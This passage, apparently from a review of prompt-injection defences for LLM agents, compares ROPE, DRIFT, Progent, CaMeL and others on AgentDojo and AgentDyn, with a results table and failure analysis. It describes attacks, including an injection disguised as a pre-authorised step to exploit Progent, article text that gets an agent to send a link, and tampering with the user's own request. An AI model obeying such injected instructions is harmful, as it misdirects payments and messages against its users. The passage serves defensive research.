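| Spotlighting | 58.9% | 44.0% | 52.6% | 36.7% | 35.4% | 46.8% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 31.2% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
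| PromptGuard 2 | 62.6% | 38.3% | 56.1% | 45.0% | 19.4% | 33.7% |
| MELON | 58.1% | 24.6% | 5.6% | 11.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Tool Filter | 55.8% | 43.4% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 47.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| DRIFT | 49.0% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | 41.2% | 34.9% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| ROPE | 58.9% | 45.5% | 3.7% | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |

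The eleventh defence, CaMeL, compiles the request into a program and tracks the source of every value. It completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model, although its developers had reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3.

ROPE has no clear lead on AgentDojo. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent, DRIFT did better than ROPE on clean utility (67.2% against 58.6%) and slightly better on the other two measures. The paper's claim that ROPE beats the strongest defences on AgentDojo utility is too broad.

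AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to change its plan as it reads. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 22 of 60 clean tasks, while DRIFT completed 11. Across four models, ROPE kept the attack success rate at 0.2–0.3% and retained 59–84% of the clean tasks that the undefended agent completed. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, ROPE completed only two more tasks than DRIFT. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so a test on another group's open-ended tasks would be useful.

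Much of the utility depends on a capable router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Replacing it with any of three cheaper models lowered clean utility on GPT-4o-mini from 36.7% to between 20.0% and 23.3% and raised ASR to between 1.6% and 5.8%, because the cheaper models loosened rules that should have stayed strict. A developer can forbid the router to loosen any default, which brought ASR to zero with every router but reduced clean utility with the cheaper ones to 15.0–18.3%.

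### Attackers who adapt to the check

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers had mostly tested out-of-band defences on fixed attacks, as they had tested filters before adaptive attackers broke them. They therefore wrote an injection to exploit a weak point in Progent, which checks each call with fixed code but has a language model that can widen the rules after reading a tool's result. The injection presented the hostile action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

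The experiment ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted injection achieved only 2.6%. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, which also needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This is weak evidence of robustness. No attack succeeded in the workspace environment even without a defence, so only two environments tested Progent. The polite disguise may also have made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds agent-security tools, acknowledge these limits. They did not try attacks that use the model's gradients or attacks that work entirely through calls the policy already allows.

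The ROPE experiments add a stronger adaptive test by running AutoDojo against several action checks on AgentDyn. ROPE's ASR stayed at or below 0.2% on all three models tested, while DRIFT's rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on Qwen3-235B. DRIFT's judge reads text that the attacker can influence, whereas ROPE's final check uses no language model. Moving the check outside the agent evidently isn't enough if the attacker can still influence what the checker reads.

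AutoDojo may not have been a very hard test of ROPE, since on undefended GPT-4o-mini its rewritten injections succeeded less often than the fixed attack (37.0% against 49.6%). ROPE also stopped every attack in a separate AgentDojo test that spread the hostile goal over several steps, whereas those attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time on the same model without a defense.

### What an action check misses

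Defenders of text-based methods can reply that many useful tasks depend on what the agent reads. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it following its instructions. The payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE treats the bill as untrusted, so it blocks the payment even though there is no attack.

This was the main reason for ROPE's mistakes on clean tasks. Across both benchmarks, 215 of 411 clean runs failed. ROPE blocked a call in 96 of them, and in 83 of those the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written. Most of the other failures also occurred without a defence. When users left the action itself to a document, agents completed 5 of 32 AgentDyn runs with ROPE and 12 without it. A developer could ask the user to approve such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that people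 tire of approving things and that an attacker can deceive them too.

Actions that the policy allows can also cause harm. One user asked an agent to send Alice a summary of an article. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link, and the agent sent it. ROPE accepted the call because the user had named Alice, and it cannot evaluate the body of a message. Of about 3,400 fixed attacks, 51 got past ROPE, and 21 of those were of this kind. ROPE's banking rules cover the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so a false "correction" to a genuine bill could make the agent overpay the right company.

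In another 23 cases the agent only recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply, and the user might then have booked it. The agent took no forbidden action, so an action check would have had nothing to inspect. Paraphrasing helped against similar false claims in Pai's tests, so a check on actions can't fully replace a defence that works on text.

### When the attacker changes the user's own request

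ROPE depends on the request being exactly what the user wrote. Suppose an attacker inserts his own account number into the woman's message before it reaches the assistant. The router treats the altered message as trusted, and the payment passes because the number appears in the request. If the router fixes the recipient to that number, ROPE will even block a payment to the real company. Narisetty and colleagues describe a related failure, in which someone tricks a user into pasting hostile text into her own message. A reworded harmful request also gets through because the policy treats its author, the user, as trusted.

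Two measures seem likely to help with altered requests, though neither paper tests them. The first is to protect the channel by having the woman's device digitally sign her message, so that the assistant could reject any message that had changed since she sent it. This wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the app she typed into, or if she had pasted in the hostile text herself.

The second is to read the task back to her before the agent does anything irreversible. The confirmation should give the details of the planned action, such as the payee's name and the amount, and reach her through a channel the attacker doesn't control, perhaps her bank's app. Asking only about unusual payments would reduce the risk that she approves everything without looking.

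If a user asks for the red mug but the robot receives an altered instruction to bring the blue one, it could say "I'm bringing you the blue mug" and give the user a moment to object. Limits on speed and force in the robot's controller would apply regardless of the instruction, which should prevent some of the collisions that SABER's attacker caused. But those limits can't detect that the robot is bringing the wrong mug.
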